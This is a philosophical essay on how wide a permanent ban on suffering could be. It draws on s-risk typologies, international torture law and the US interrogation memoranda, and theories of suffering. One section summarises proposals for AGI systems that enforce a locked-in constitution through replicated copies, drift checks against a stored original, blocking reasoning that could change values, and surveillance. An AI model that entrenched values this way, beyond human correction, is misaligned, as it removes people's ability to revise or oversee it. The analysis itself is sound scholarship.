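# The Scope of a Permanent Ban on Suffering

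## What a permanent ban is and the choices that set its scope

A permanent ban on suffering prohibits causing, or allowing, some or all kinds of suffering. The civilization that adopts it intends to keep it for as long as the civilization lasts, and the ban has no ordinary route to repeal. By contrast, a legislature can repeal an animal-welfare act, and a state can usually withdraw from a human-rights treaty. Nobody has adopted a permanent ban. The idea comes from moral philosophers and from researchers who study the very long-run future, and it rests on two disputable beliefs.

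One belief is that the future could hold far more suffering than the present. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classifies the ways this might happen. An "s-risk" is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, several orders of magnitude more than all the suffering that exists today, so even factory farming does not qualify. The other belief is that some generation, possibly a near one, may gain the power to set rules that its descendants will not undo.

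If we grant both, the hard part is deciding what to forbid. Almost anyone would support a rule against torturing people for fun, but many of the same people would object to one that also covered the dentist, the pig farmer, the couple who have a child knowing it will sometimes be miserable, and the hiker who walks past a wounded deer. The scope of a ban is the set of acts, omissions and states it covers. Scope matters more in a permanent ban than in ordinary law, because a bad choice cannot be amended later.

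### How a rule could become permanent

The usual word for an event that fixes some part of the long-run future is lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by the research organisation Forethought, defines a feature of the future as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a realistic chance. Human extinction counts, as does the scattering of independent groups across space if it makes global coordination permanently impossible. The paper is mainly concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and will very probably never adopt any from outside it.

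Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman deliberately define lock-in in terms of probability. Under Toby Ord's older definition, lock-in makes key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. The three do not use it because it requires asking who could make the change, which is an awkward question when a society has designed its own members to dislike certain changes. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument. A permanent ban is a particular kind of lock-in, one that is chosen, and it could arise in either way.

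History gives little reason to expect a rule to last. Foreign powers, the deaths of leaders, new technology and internal revolt have ended most regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire stood for about a century before the Spanish and their allies invaded. Even when a text such as the Bible survives, its writers do not, so nobody can ask them about dilemmas they never faced. Finnveden and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these weaknesses. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

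Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a single dominant power, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that wants to keep some constitution in force indefinitely. It would proceed like this:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
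2. Give that AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether the working systems, which learn as they go, have drifted from their goals.

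MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a question arises about the US Constitution. Two countries could also bind each other this way by treaty, provided each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

The original paper gives the engineering details. If several copies store the same data, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. An institution could guard against drift by asking many systems with slightly different histories a hard question and taking the majority view. A very cautious institution could block any line of reasoning that might change its systems' values, even if that meant halting philosophy. An institution could prepare for catastrophes by keeping energy sources that do not depend on sunlight, and it would rely on surveillance to guard against rivals.

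Finnveden and colleagues claim that such stability is feasible, but make no strong claim that anyone will build it. They regard the arguments about storing information and fending off disruption as solid. They are less sure that AI systems would faithfully carry out the intended values. That depends on solving the alignment problem (how to give an AI the goals its makers intend), which they say is still unsolved. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a stagnant society could manage that. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely feasible than not, setting aside an encounter with aliens.

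Their sketch fits a ban on weapons better than a ban on suffering. One of their examples of a value that an institution could preserve is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, and the surveillance they describe mainly involves spotting armies, arsenals and unauthorised settlements in space. An institution enforcing a ban on suffering would need to see into homes, barns and running computer programs and tell whether something in there is in pain, and the argument for durability doesn't show that it could.

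### The case for a floor, and the worry about it

Most people who write about lock-in fear it, because the thing a powerful group is most likely to make permanent is its own power. Yet Finnveden and colleagues allow that some things, such as basic human rights, might be good to make predictably true for a very long time. They add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from later taking over permanently. The arrangement they find plausible is an institution that resists every source of change except a few endorsed ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They also point to outcomes that many groups would agree should never happen, such as the use of weapons that could bring down civilization.

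Niki, the author of a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Don’t settle for less than 3 galaxies*, turns this into a proposal. The post begins with Columbus, who came back from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months Spain and Portugal had finished negotiating a treaty that divided the Americas between them, on the strength of one visit to the Caribbean and with no maps. Agreements about the long-run future could come faster than that and on equally poor information. So people should start now to "build a floor": to work out which futures nearly everyone would want to lock out, even though nobody knows which future to aim for. The post has four candidates:

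- immortal sadistic dictators
- forcing someone to live forever against their will
- a stagnant monoculture everywhere, forever
- designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering

A floor is attractive because people who disagree about the best life may still agree about the worst. MacAskill's later essay, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), warns against picking an ideal end state and steering toward it, and a floor doesn't require that. But of the four candidates, only the sadistic dictator is mainly about inflicting suffering. Compulsory immortality wrongs people by overriding what they want, whether or not they are in pain. People in the monoculture might be quite comfortable. The rule about lying minds protects the evidence that any ban on suffering would need. Niki concedes that some of the four may be less universal than they look, or may "break in counterintuitive ways."

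The usual objection to a permanent ban is that present moral views are probably mistaken somewhere, as every earlier generation's were. A permanent ban written in a century that accepted slavery would have made its exemptions for slavery permanent too. One reader of *Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies* replied that a fairly comprehensive process of reflection should come before any lasting decision, and doubted that humanity would be patient enough to go through one. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. He suggests the same could happen to a moral agreement, so that a world that at first commits only to some minimal norms slides into a much fuller lock-in.

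Moral error could make a ban on suffering too narrow, leaving out victims whom later people recognise, or too wide, forbidding things that later people rightly value. A ban that is too narrow is easier to repair, because later generations can add ordinary laws to it, provided the text does not also permanently permit whatever it leaves out. They cannot loosen a permanent ban that is too wide. This is some reason to start narrow, but not a decisive one, because ordinary laws can lapse, and a permanent ban is meant to protect beings for whom a lapse would be a catastrophe. A ban can also do harm unrelated to suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs astronomical suffering together with extinction and the loss of positive value, partly because measures that reduce one risk can increase another.

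### The questions of scope

"Ban suffering" leaves at least five things undecided:

- **Severity.** Does the ban begin at the intensity of torture, or does it cover any suffering at all? The level at which it begins is its severity threshold.
- **Kind.** Does suffering mean feeling bad, or does it include preference frustration, the non-fulfilment of what a being wants, whether or not it feels bad?
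- **Deliberateness.** Does the ban cover only intended harm, which an agent aims at as an end or as a means, or also foreseen harm, which the agent expects to cause without aiming at it?
- **Omission.** Does an agent break the ban by failing to prevent suffering that it did not cause?
- **Creation.** Does bringing a being into existence count as causing the suffering in its life?

A drafter would have to say whose suffering counts as well. Baumann notes that s-risks can affect humans, other animals or artificial minds.

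Baumann's main classification is by cause, and it closely matches the questions about deliberateness and omission. Agential s-risks come from agents who want to do harm, out of sadism, hatred of an outgroup or a wish for revenge. Incidental s-risks are by-products of pursuing something else, such as cheap meat, scientific knowledge or entertainment, by people who are indifferent to the suffering or unwilling to pay to avoid it. Natural s-risks, such as hunger and disease among wild animals, have no powerful agent behind them. A ban on intended harm would cover only the agential kind. Baumann calls the suffering of wild animals on a distant planet natural if life arose there by itself. If human settlers bring the animals there, the same suffering becomes incidental, and a ban on foreseen harm would cover it.

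Five model bans show the range of possible scopes. They differ in how they treat severity, deliberateness and omission. Each is compatible with either answer to the questions about kind and about creation.

| Model ban | Severity covered | Intended harm | Foreseen harm | Failure to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | Extreme only | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deliberate-harm ban | Any | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
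| Foreseen-harm ban | Extreme only | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Duty-to-prevent ban | Extreme only | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden where prevention is possible |
| Widest ban | Any | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The severity and deliberateness of suffering vary independently, so they don't form a single scale. An interrogator who burns a prisoner to get a confession inflicts extreme suffering on purpose, while a child who pinches another out of spite inflicts mild suffering on purpose. A farmer who keeps pigs in agony because good housing costs more causes extreme suffering without aiming at it, and a nurse whose needle stings causes mild suffering without aiming at it.

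The narrow ban prohibits only the interrogator's conduct. The deliberate-harm ban also prohibits the child's pinch but permits the farmer's conduct, while the foreseen-harm ban also prohibits the farmer's conduct but permits the pinch, so neither is stricter than the other. Even the duty-to-prevent ban, which obliges people to rescue strangers from agony, permits the pinch. So anyone who finds the narrow ban too weak still has to say how it is too weak, because the arguments for lowering the severity threshold are different from the arguments for dropping the requirement of intent.

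### How bad something is, and what to forbid

People who argue about these choices often confuse two kinds of claim. One is a claim about value, such as that a minute of torture is worse than any number of headaches. This example is a claim of lexical priority, meaning that some amount of one bad is worse than any amount of another. The other kind of claim is a prohibition, such as that nobody may torture. The existing debate on torture suggests that an absolute prohibition does not need an absolute claim about value to support it.

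Letwin (2022), in *A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR*, considers the hardest case, a ban with no exceptions. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment in all circumstances. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on well-being, so they can always imagine an emergency in which torture would be best. Letwin starts by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which settles what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. A utilitarian can keep well-being as the criterion and still conclude that people do best with firm rules.

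He then compares three possible moral rules: an absolute right against torture, a right with a short list of exceptions, and a right with open-ended exceptions. He rejects the third because officials in an emergency will overrate the danger in front of them and abuse the exceptions. He argues that nobody can know enough about the long-run effects of the other two to say which is better, so a utilitarian may choose the absolute right.

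The case for an absolute ban is stronger in law, and many writers who think torture is occasionally justified still want an absolute legal ban. Letwin reports five reasons from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, none of which requires lexical priority. People with unjust aims tend to believe their aims are just. Those who know their aims are unjust will claim otherwise. People whose aims are just will be tempted to see a justification where none exists. A rule with exceptions is not practical to enforce. And unjustified torture is far more common than cases where someone refrained from torture that would have been justified.

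The reasoning carries over well to the narrow ban but less well to the others, because all five reasons concern people who would torture on a pretext. A duty to prevent suffering could be abused in a different way, as a pretext for interference, and a strict rule of prevention would make that worse. Permanence is a further difficulty. Letwin thinks inhuman treatment can sometimes be morally justified, as when a very poor state must lock up dangerous criminals and can afford only inhuman cells. He supports an absolute legal ban in Europe because European states are rich enough to do better. That is a good argument for a treaty among those states today, but the members of a ban that must hold for a million years may not stay rich. McMahan's reasons similarly depend on self-deception and weak enforcement staying as common as they are now.

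Someone can also hold the value behind a permanent ban but oppose the rule. She may believe that no amount of happiness could make up for a single case of torture, yet vote against the ban because she distrusts whoever would end up controlling its enforcement. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that someone who becomes a global dictator is more likely than other people to be a sadist and to torture enemies for entertainment.

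## How international law defines and bans torture

The international ban on torture is the closest existing thing to a permanent ban on suffering. No emergency excuses a breach of it, and its drafters had to settle several of the same questions of scope. Lawyers have argued over their answers for decades, so we have some evidence of how well such wording works in practice.

The main treaty is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984), which came into force in 1987. A guide in the Atlas of Torture, an online database, divides the definition in Article 1 into four elements, all of which are required. The act must inflict severe pain or suffering, be intentional, have a certain kind of purpose, and be carried out by a public official or with an official's backing. The definition excludes pain or suffering from lawful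 punishment.

### The definition and what falls outside it

The pain or suffering may be physical or mental, but it must be severe. The Convention does not define "severe", set a scale or list methods, and most of the later disputes arise from these gaps. The victim must also be "a person", so Article 1 does not cover a laboratory monkey, however much it suffers, and would not cover an artificial mind unless a court first recognised it as a person. The phrase "any act" also leaves room to argue about whether deliberately not feeding a prisoner counts.

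The infliction must be intentional, so accidents are not torture, and neither is the agony of a patient whose hospital has run out of morphine. The text is unclear on whether knowing that severe suffering will follow counts as intent, and American lawyers later used this ambiguity.

Article 1 gives examples of the purposes that qualify: getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating, coercing, and "any reason based on discrimination of any kind". The list is open-ended, but every item on it is something a state might want, so torture for amusement is a marginal case under the Convention. A prosecutor could probably bring a sadistic jailer under the definition by showing that he also meant to intimidate. The US Congress left the purpose requirement out of its own criminal statute and required a stricter kind of intent instead.

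Suffering counts as torture under Article 1 only if a public official inflicts it, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it. A kidnapper who burns his victim therefore does not commit torture in this sense if the police are doing their best to catch him. This limit makes some sense because human-rights treaties bind states, and ordinary criminal law already covers the kidnapper. It makes less sense to people who look after victims. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, notes that the torturer's identity need not matter when officials identify an asylum seeker's special needs, since the consequences are grave either way. "Acquiescence" is the only word in the definition that covers a failure to act, and it applies only to officials who let deliberate cruelty happen.

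The exclusion removes pain "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions". Few states would have signed a treaty that made ordinary imprisonment torture. But if national law decides which sanctions are lawful, a legislature could take flogging out of the definition by legalizing it, and if international standards decide, the exclusion is much narrower. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such clause. In *Tyrer* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the birching of a schoolboy, which an Isle of Man court had ordered in accordance with local law.

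Article 1 is narrower than the narrow ban, which would also cover torture by private kidnappers and sadists. The Convention requires states to take effective measures to prevent torture on their territory, and to make torture, attempts at it and complicity in it crimes. Article 16 also requires them to prevent "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" that falls short of torture, again only where officials are involved. The Convention does not define this lesser category and attaches fewer duties to it. States must train their officials, review their interrogation rules and investigate complaints of such treatment, but Article 16 does not require them to make it a crime.

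Article 1 ends with a clause that preserves any treaty or national law of wider application. A narrow permanent ban would need something similar.

### What "absolute" means here

To derogate from a treaty is to suspend some of its duties during an emergency. Article 2 of the UN Convention rules this out for torture. No war, threat of war, political instability or other emergency can justify torture, and neither can an order from a superior. Article 3 of the European Convention, which Letwin defended on utilitarian grounds, is just as strict. The European Court of Human Rights (1978) held that states may not derogate from it even when an emergency threatens "the life of the nation".

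The treaties differ on ill-treatment that falls short of torture. The European ban covers both torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, even in emergencies, whereas the emergency clause of the UN Convention mentions only torture. A government that persuades a court that its methods were inhuman but not torture therefore gains little at the European court in Strasbourg, though it may gain a good deal elsewhere.

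Many lawyers also regard the ban as a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, so two states could not legally agree to torture each other's dissidents. Courts in the United States have called the torture ban a peremptory norm, as did a British court in the case of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet.

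No circumstance excuses torture, but this does not make the ban permanent. A state can leave the UN Convention on a year's notice, though the peremptory norm against torture would still bind it. The Vienna Convention allows a later norm of the same rank to replace an earlier one, so the norm against torture would lapse if the world's states as a whole came to accept it.

### How the severity line moved

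In 1971 the police in Northern Ireland used five interrogation techniques on 14 detainees: making them stand against a wall, hooding them, subjecting them to noise, depriving them of sleep, and depriving them of food and drink. No official document authorised the techniques, which instructors from an English intelligence centre had taught orally at a seminar that April. Ireland brought a case against the United Kingdom. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the European Court of Human Rights did, found unanimously that the techniques, used together, were torture. The British government did not contest this finding before the Court.

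The judges overturned the finding of torture. They accepted that the techniques had caused intense physical and mental suffering and acute psychiatric disturbance, which made the treatment inhuman and degrading, and so a breach of Article 3. But they thought the word "torture" carried a "special stigma", and they reserved it for suffering of a particular intensity and cruelty.

The judges did not say how to measure that intensity. They called the minimum level of severity relative, depending on the length of the treatment, its effects and sometimes the victim's sex, age and health, and they judged each practice separately. Police at Palace Barracks had repeatedly beaten prisoners, sometimes causing substantial injury, which the Court found to be inhuman treatment but not torture. Soldiers and police at Ballykinler, a military camp, had made detainees do painful exercises in extreme discomfort.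 The Court called this practice "discreditable and reprehensible" but found no breach. If severity is relative, no list of forbidden acts can capture it, because an hour of forced standing against a wall may fall below the minimum for a fit recruit but above it for an old man with a bad heart.

In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights broadened what could count as torture. French police investigating drug trafficking had held Ahmed Selmouni for several days in 1991. They beat him until marks covered almost all of his body, dragged him by the hair, urinated on him and threatened him with a blowlamp. France cited the 1978 ruling, among others, to argue that this was not torture. The judges took the word "severe" from the UN definition and repeated that severity is relative. They also said that some acts formerly classed as inhuman or degrading could count as torture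 in future, because the European Convention is a "living instrument" and the standard of protection keeps rising. They found that the police had tortured Selmouni.

The case cannot be compared exactly with Palace Barracks because it also involved sexual humiliation and a blowlamp. But in both cases police who wanted confessions beat people repeatedly, and the Court classified the treatment differently. It did not reclassify the earlier case. In 2018 it refused Ireland's request to revise the 1978 judgment in light of new evidence, according to Law Pluralism's case summary *Ireland v. The United Kingdom*.

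### The American memoranda

The United States, by contrast, narrowed the definition. When it ratified the UN Convention in 1994, it attached an "understanding" that the Senate had approved four years earlier. Under this understanding, an act is torture only if someone "specifically intended" it to inflict severe pain or suffering. Mental suffering counts only if it is prolonged harm from one of four causes: severe physical pain, inflicted or threatened; drugs or other procedures calculated to profoundly disrupt the senses or personality; a threat of imminent death; or a threat to do such things to someone else. Congress put nearly the same words into the criminal statute. The motive was respectable, since the Convention required states to make torture a crime, and government witnesses had told the Senate that the Convention's definition of mental suffering was too vague for American criminal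 law. But the narrower wording excluded lasting mental harm from any other cause.

The most notorious reading of the statute is *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), a memorandum to the White House counsel from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch. Its lawyers first used dictionaries to define "severe" as hard to endure. They then found the phrase "severe pain" in federal statutes on health benefits, which define a medical emergency as a condition with acute symptoms, such as severe pain, that would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious harm without treatment. From this the lawyers inferred that pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or death.

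The lawyers were equally strict about intent. On their 2002 reading, severe pain had to be the torturer's "precise objective". Someone who knew for certain that it would follow, but had a different aim, lacked the required intent. They gave the example of a man who robbed a bank at gunpoint and then lingered, hoping the police would catch him and send him back to prison, where he could get treatment for alcoholism. He knowingly took the money by force but did not intend to keep it. The lawyers conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from knowledge. They also thought that an honest belief that no severe pain would result was a defence, even if the belief was unreasonable.

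The strict reading does not help an interrogator who burns a prisoner for a confession, because he intends the pain as a means of getting it. It is more helpful to one who uses cold or sleep deprivation, since he can claim that he meant to tire and confuse the prisoner and only foresaw the suffering.

The 2002 lawyers also used foreign rulings on sensory deprivation to argue that many techniques, including the British five, fell short of torture, according to *The Five Techniques*, an article from the British human-rights organisation EachOther. The distinction the judges drew in 1978 had not affected whether Britain was in breach, but in Washington it helped the lawyers argue that similar methods were not criminal. They also argued that the president's war powers might bar prosecution and that necessity or self-defence might excuse an interrogator, which would restore exceptions that the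 treaty rules out. A companion memorandum of the same date approved the CIA's techniques method by method, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *New ’02 torture memo disclosed*.

The department withdrew the main memorandum in June 2004 and replaced it that December with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004). The new memorandum dropped the comparison with organ failure because the health statutes treat severe pain as a possible sign of an emergency and do not say how bad pain must be to count as severe. It also rejected "excruciating and agonizing", wording that the Reagan administration had proposed and the Senate had not adopted. It accepted that physical suffering could be torture without severe pain if it was intense and lasting. It acknowledged that there is no objective way to measure pain, and so relied on decided cases. In one,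 an American appeals court held that Libyan officials accused of detaining a woman incommunicado and threatening to kill her if she tried to leave had not committed torture.

The new memorandum defined "severe" noticeably more widely, but the office went on approving the CIA's techniques. According to a footnote in the memorandum, the office had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that any of the conclusions would change. In May 2005 one of its lawyers, Steven Bradbury, applied the new definition to a list of the techniques in *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2005) and found that none of them, used as specified, broke the law. In a further memorandum that month, Bradbury (2005) concluded that Article 16, which covers the lesser category of ill-treatment, did not apply to the techniques where and as the CIA used them. If it had applied,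 he wrote, the test would have been whether the conduct "shocks the conscience".

The legal philosopher Waldron (2004) objects to the narrowing in *Torture and Positive Law* because he sees the torture ban as a legal archetype, a rule that stands for the law's whole commitment against brutality. If he is right, a loophole in the ban also harms people other than those it leaves unprotected.

### Whether the bans reduce torture

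About 84% of countries had a torture ban in their constitutions by the mid-2010s, according to Chilton and Versteeg. It is hard to test whether these bans work. Torture happens in secret, and monitors tend to judge more strictly as standards rise, so a country that improves can look unchanged. Countries that adopt a ban also differ from those that do not, and these differences might explain their records better than the ban does. In *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions*, Chilton and Versteeg (2015) used new data meant to correct the biases in earlier measures, and a method that uses information about countries' constitutional commitments to reduce the bias from these differences. They then repeated the analysis with conventional data and methods. Neither analysis found evidence that the bans had reduced torture by an amount that was statistically significant or large enough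 to matter.

This null result does not prove that the bans do nothing. Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that the data are flawed and may have failed to capture a real effect, and that the bans may need more time to work. Constitutional bans spread mostly in the three decades before the study, and a permanent ban would have far longer to take effect.

Law might also work indirectly, by making the public less willing to tolerate torture. Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested this with a survey experiment in *International law, constitutional law, and public support for torture*. They found no significant drop in support among people who were told that torture violates international or constitutional law. But an argument in a survey is weak exposure to law, and the experiment could not measure the effect of growing up under a ban.

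Government promises have a poor record too. In February 1977 the British Attorney General promised the European Court, without qualification, that interrogators would never again use the five techniques. British soldiers used them again in Iraq in 2003, and a detainee named Baha Mousa died, as EachOther recounts.

A likely reason for all this is that the government that might torture also runs the police and the prisons. Between August 1971 and November 1974, the Northern Ireland police received 1,105 complaints of assault or ill-treatment by their officers. Prosecutors brought 23 cases and won six convictions. Some of the complaints may have been false, but the European Commission found no thorough official investigation in any of the illustrative cases it studied. Outside scrutiny seems to have helped somewhat. A new Director of Public Prosecutions had a say in these cases from 1972. By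 January 1977, he had ordered 218 members of the security forces, including soldiers, prosecuted for assault, and courts had convicted 155 of them. In France, the officers who beat Selmouni did not appear before the criminal court until seven years later. The 2015 finding may therefore be better evidence about governments policing themselves than about bans in general.

One alternative is to create an institution with a stake in the ban. Knowles (2020) studies the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, which the Obama administration set up inside the FBI in 2010 to question prisoners without coercion and show other agencies that this works. The staff of such a body can win arguments inside a government that a treaty would not settle, but a later administration can close the body.

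The machine enforcement that Finnveden and colleagues describe would go much further. A system whose goal was the ban itself would have no need for a prisoner's information, and so no reason to write anything like the 2002 memorandum. Nobody has tried this, so there is no evidence on whether it would work. The legal history also shows a drawback. The European judges could count more cruelty as torture in 1999 because they were free to read an old text by new standards, and American lawyers used the same freedom to count less in 2002. A system that regularly checked itself against a stored original, as in MacAskill's sketch, would prevent both changes. If such a system had locked in the Court's 1978 reading, it would treat *Selmouni* as an error to correct, and if its ban covered only torture, it would permit the five techniques indefinitely.

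## Suffering as bad feeling or as frustrated wants

The UN Convention did not need to define suffering. A prisoner being beaten feels terrible and also wants the beating to stop, so a court can convict the jailer without deciding whether the wrong lies in the feeling or in the unmet want. But some patients, some animals and perhaps some artificial minds have one without the other. A permanent ban would have to deal with those cases, and whom it protected would depend on which account of suffering it used.

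On a hedonic account, suffering is felt unpleasantness, and a being that feels nothing cannot suffer. On a preference account, the aim is to prevent preferences from being frustrated. Hybrid accounts usually require both an unpleasant experience and a wish that it stop. Everyday English doesn't settle which account is right, since we say that people suffer headaches, teams suffer defeats and shorelines suffer erosion.

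### What the accounts claim

The hedonic account has to explain what makes an experience unpleasant. One answer is that all bad experiences share a distinctive feeling. If so, we should be able to find it by paying attention, but a toothache, a bereavement and a dull afternoon don't seem to have any such feeling in common. The usual alternative is that an experience is unpleasant because the person having it wants it to stop. But this makes the account a hybrid, since it explains suffering partly by feelings and partly by wants.

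Michael Brady's *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue* (2021) defends a hybrid of this sort. Brady defines an unpleasant experience as a sensation plus a desire that the sensation not be occurring. On his view, someone suffers if and only if she has an unpleasant experience and also desires, at that moment, that the whole experience not be occurring.

The extra desire separates suffering from mere unpleasantness. Christian Miller, one of the commentators, objected that someone who barely notices a tiny itch and quickly scratches it surely isn't suffering. Brady replies that the itch was unpleasant, and that her desire to be rid of the sensation is enough to explain the scratch, so she need not have had the further desire that makes for suffering. Miller also complained that wanting one's suffering to end becomes, on this definition, a want about a want about a want. Brady grants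 that an account on which suffering is more than unpleasantness may have to be this complex. The widest ban covers suffering of any intensity, so itches would violate it on a hedonic account but mostly would not on Brady's.

Preference accounts leave out feeling altogether. In *Preferences*, a collection they edited, Fehige and Wessels (1998) write that they believe "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences". Christoph Fehige's own paper in the collection argues for antifrustrationism, the view that frustrated preferences are bad and satisfied ones merely avoid that badness. Fehige asks us to suppose that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. She now has a new satisfied preference, but it would be odd to say that we have done her any good. If we haven't, a satisfied preference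 is no better than no preference at all. A frustrated preference is worse than none, so only frustration counts.

Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, places antifrustrationism among theories that explain a good life entirely as the absence of bad things. He also quotes Peter Singer, who once compared creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference merely cancels. Antifrustrationism has the strange implication that a long, delighted life with one small frustrated wish is exactly as bad as a short life that contains only that frustration, and slightly worse than no life at all. A drafter can ban the frustration of wants without accepting this, because a ban on something bad need not imply that nothing is good.

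Tranquilism falls between the hedonic and preference accounts. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) draws on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas and holds that the only bad thing in an experience is craving, which he defines as a conscious need to change something about one's current experience. A craving can come from attention to something absent, as when a smoker longs for a cigarette, or to something present, such as a tight shoe or an agonising wound. The stronger the craving, the worse the experience. An experience without cravings, whether it is ecstasy, calm, or eating potatoes without thinking of pizza, is as good as an experience can be.

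Cravings, which are easy to mistake for preferences, exist only while a person feels them. Her preferences represent her goals and persist even while she is unconscious. Gloor imagines longing at work for a day at the beach, then getting into a conversation with a colleague and forgetting about it. On his view the problem is gone, but on a preference account the wish is still unmet if it outlasts the distraction. Gloor offers tranquilism only as a theory of how good or bad experiences are, and he allows that a person's goals may matter as well.

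### Five cases that separate them

The choice among these accounts matters in unusual cases for a ban that depends on the meaning of "suffering", and a very long future will contain many such cases. For many other purposes, the choice may not matter. Miller suspected that nothing in the later chapters of Brady's book depended on its definition of suffering, and Brady shares the worry. The table shows whether the ban has anything to forbid under each account.

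| Case | Felt unpleasantness | Frustrated preferences | Brady | Gloor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain that does not bother the patient | No | The injury, if she objects to it | No | No |
| Grief that a widow would not wish away | Yes | The death, not the grief | Only if she also wants it to stop | Only while she has cravings |
| A betrayal the victim never discovers | No | Yes | No | No |
| An agent with goals but no feelings | No | Yes | No | No |
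| An animal with feelings but few plans | Yes | Its present wants | If it can want a feeling to stop | If it has cravings |

People with pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, report that they feel pain but that it does not bother them. Some patients on morphine report much the same. Gloor thinks that if these reports are accurate, they support his view, since the pain seems to give nobody a moral reason to end it. A hedonist can agree by saying that the pain has lost its unpleasantness. Only a theory that equated suffering with the bare sensation of pain would have to disagree. This is a reason to leave the word "pain" out of a permanent ban, or at least not to use it as a separate term, as the Convention does in "pain or suffering". But someone who deliberately burned an asymbolia patient would not break a ban on felt suffering, so ordinary assault laws would have to protect the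 patient.

The grieving widow is a worse problem for Brady's definition. Suppose a doctor offers her a pill that would end her grief, and she refuses it because she thinks her husband deserves to be mourned. Most people would call her grief suffering, and so would a hedonist. On Brady's definition, she is suffering only if she also wants the feeling to stop, despite her considered refusal. If she doesn't, she isn't suffering, which is hard to believe. Gloor's distinction between visceral cravings and reflective desires handles the case better, because she can crave relief and still decide, on reflection, to refuse the pill.

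Whether her grief counts as suffering is a separate question from whether anyone should remove it. Brady holds that some suffering is a fitting response, as pain is to bodily damage, and that remorse is useful because it moves people to apologise and make amends. The widest ban makes no exception for such suffering. A friend who tells a man how badly he treated his brother, foreseeing his remorse, would break that ban on nearly every account in the table.

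The accounts differ most sharply over undiscovered betrayal. Suppose a man deceives his wife for forty years and she dies happy. On the hedonic account, Brady's account and tranquilism, she did not suffer, because nothing about her experience went wrong. On Fehige's view, people need not be aware of their preferences. Ajantaival quotes him as saying that what counts is the attitude they would have towards something "if they fully represented it", and she would have hated the deception. Ajantaival also describes a theory on which the deception could be bad for her regardless of her feelings or wants, because the theory lists being manipulated and having false beliefs among the things that are bad for anyone.

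Whether a ban on frustrating preferences would protect an agent with goals but no feelings depends on what counts as a preference. Allan Gibbard notes in his contribution to the 1998 collection that classical decision theory treats preference as a disposition to choose. A program that reliably steers towards some outcomes and away from others has preferences in that sense, even if it has no conscious experience. A ban that used this definition would protect the program and might also protect companies and simple control systems, none of which a ban on felt suffering would protect.

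Animals create the opposite risk, because a hen has feelings but no long-term plans to frustrate. Gloor points out that some beings might be able to suffer without being able to form preferences or goals, and a ban that counted only goals would leave them out. Brady's definition could also leave out hens and newborn babies, if wanting an unpleasant experience to stop takes a sophisticated thought about one's own mind. A defender can answer that a hen plainly wants to be warm, and that wanting a bad feeling to end takes no more sophistication than that. This seems right, but a permanent ban should say so in its text. Otherwise an interpreter who preferred the demanding reading could remove hens, and perhaps babies, from its protection without any change to the wording.

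### What torture-level would mean

The narrow ban, the foreseen-harm ban and the duty-to-prevent ban all apply only to suffering at least as intense as torture. The accounts of suffering differ on whether this is the intensity of a bad feeling or of a frustrated want.

On a hedonic account, suffering is bad feeling, so whoever drafts the ban needs a scale for measuring feelings. The ban then covers every being that feels, and it depends entirely on detecting whether and how much each one feels. If enforcers wrongly concluded that fish or some kind of machine felt nothing, the ban would not protect them until the mistake was corrected. Such mistakes would be more likely if some minds were built to misreport their states.

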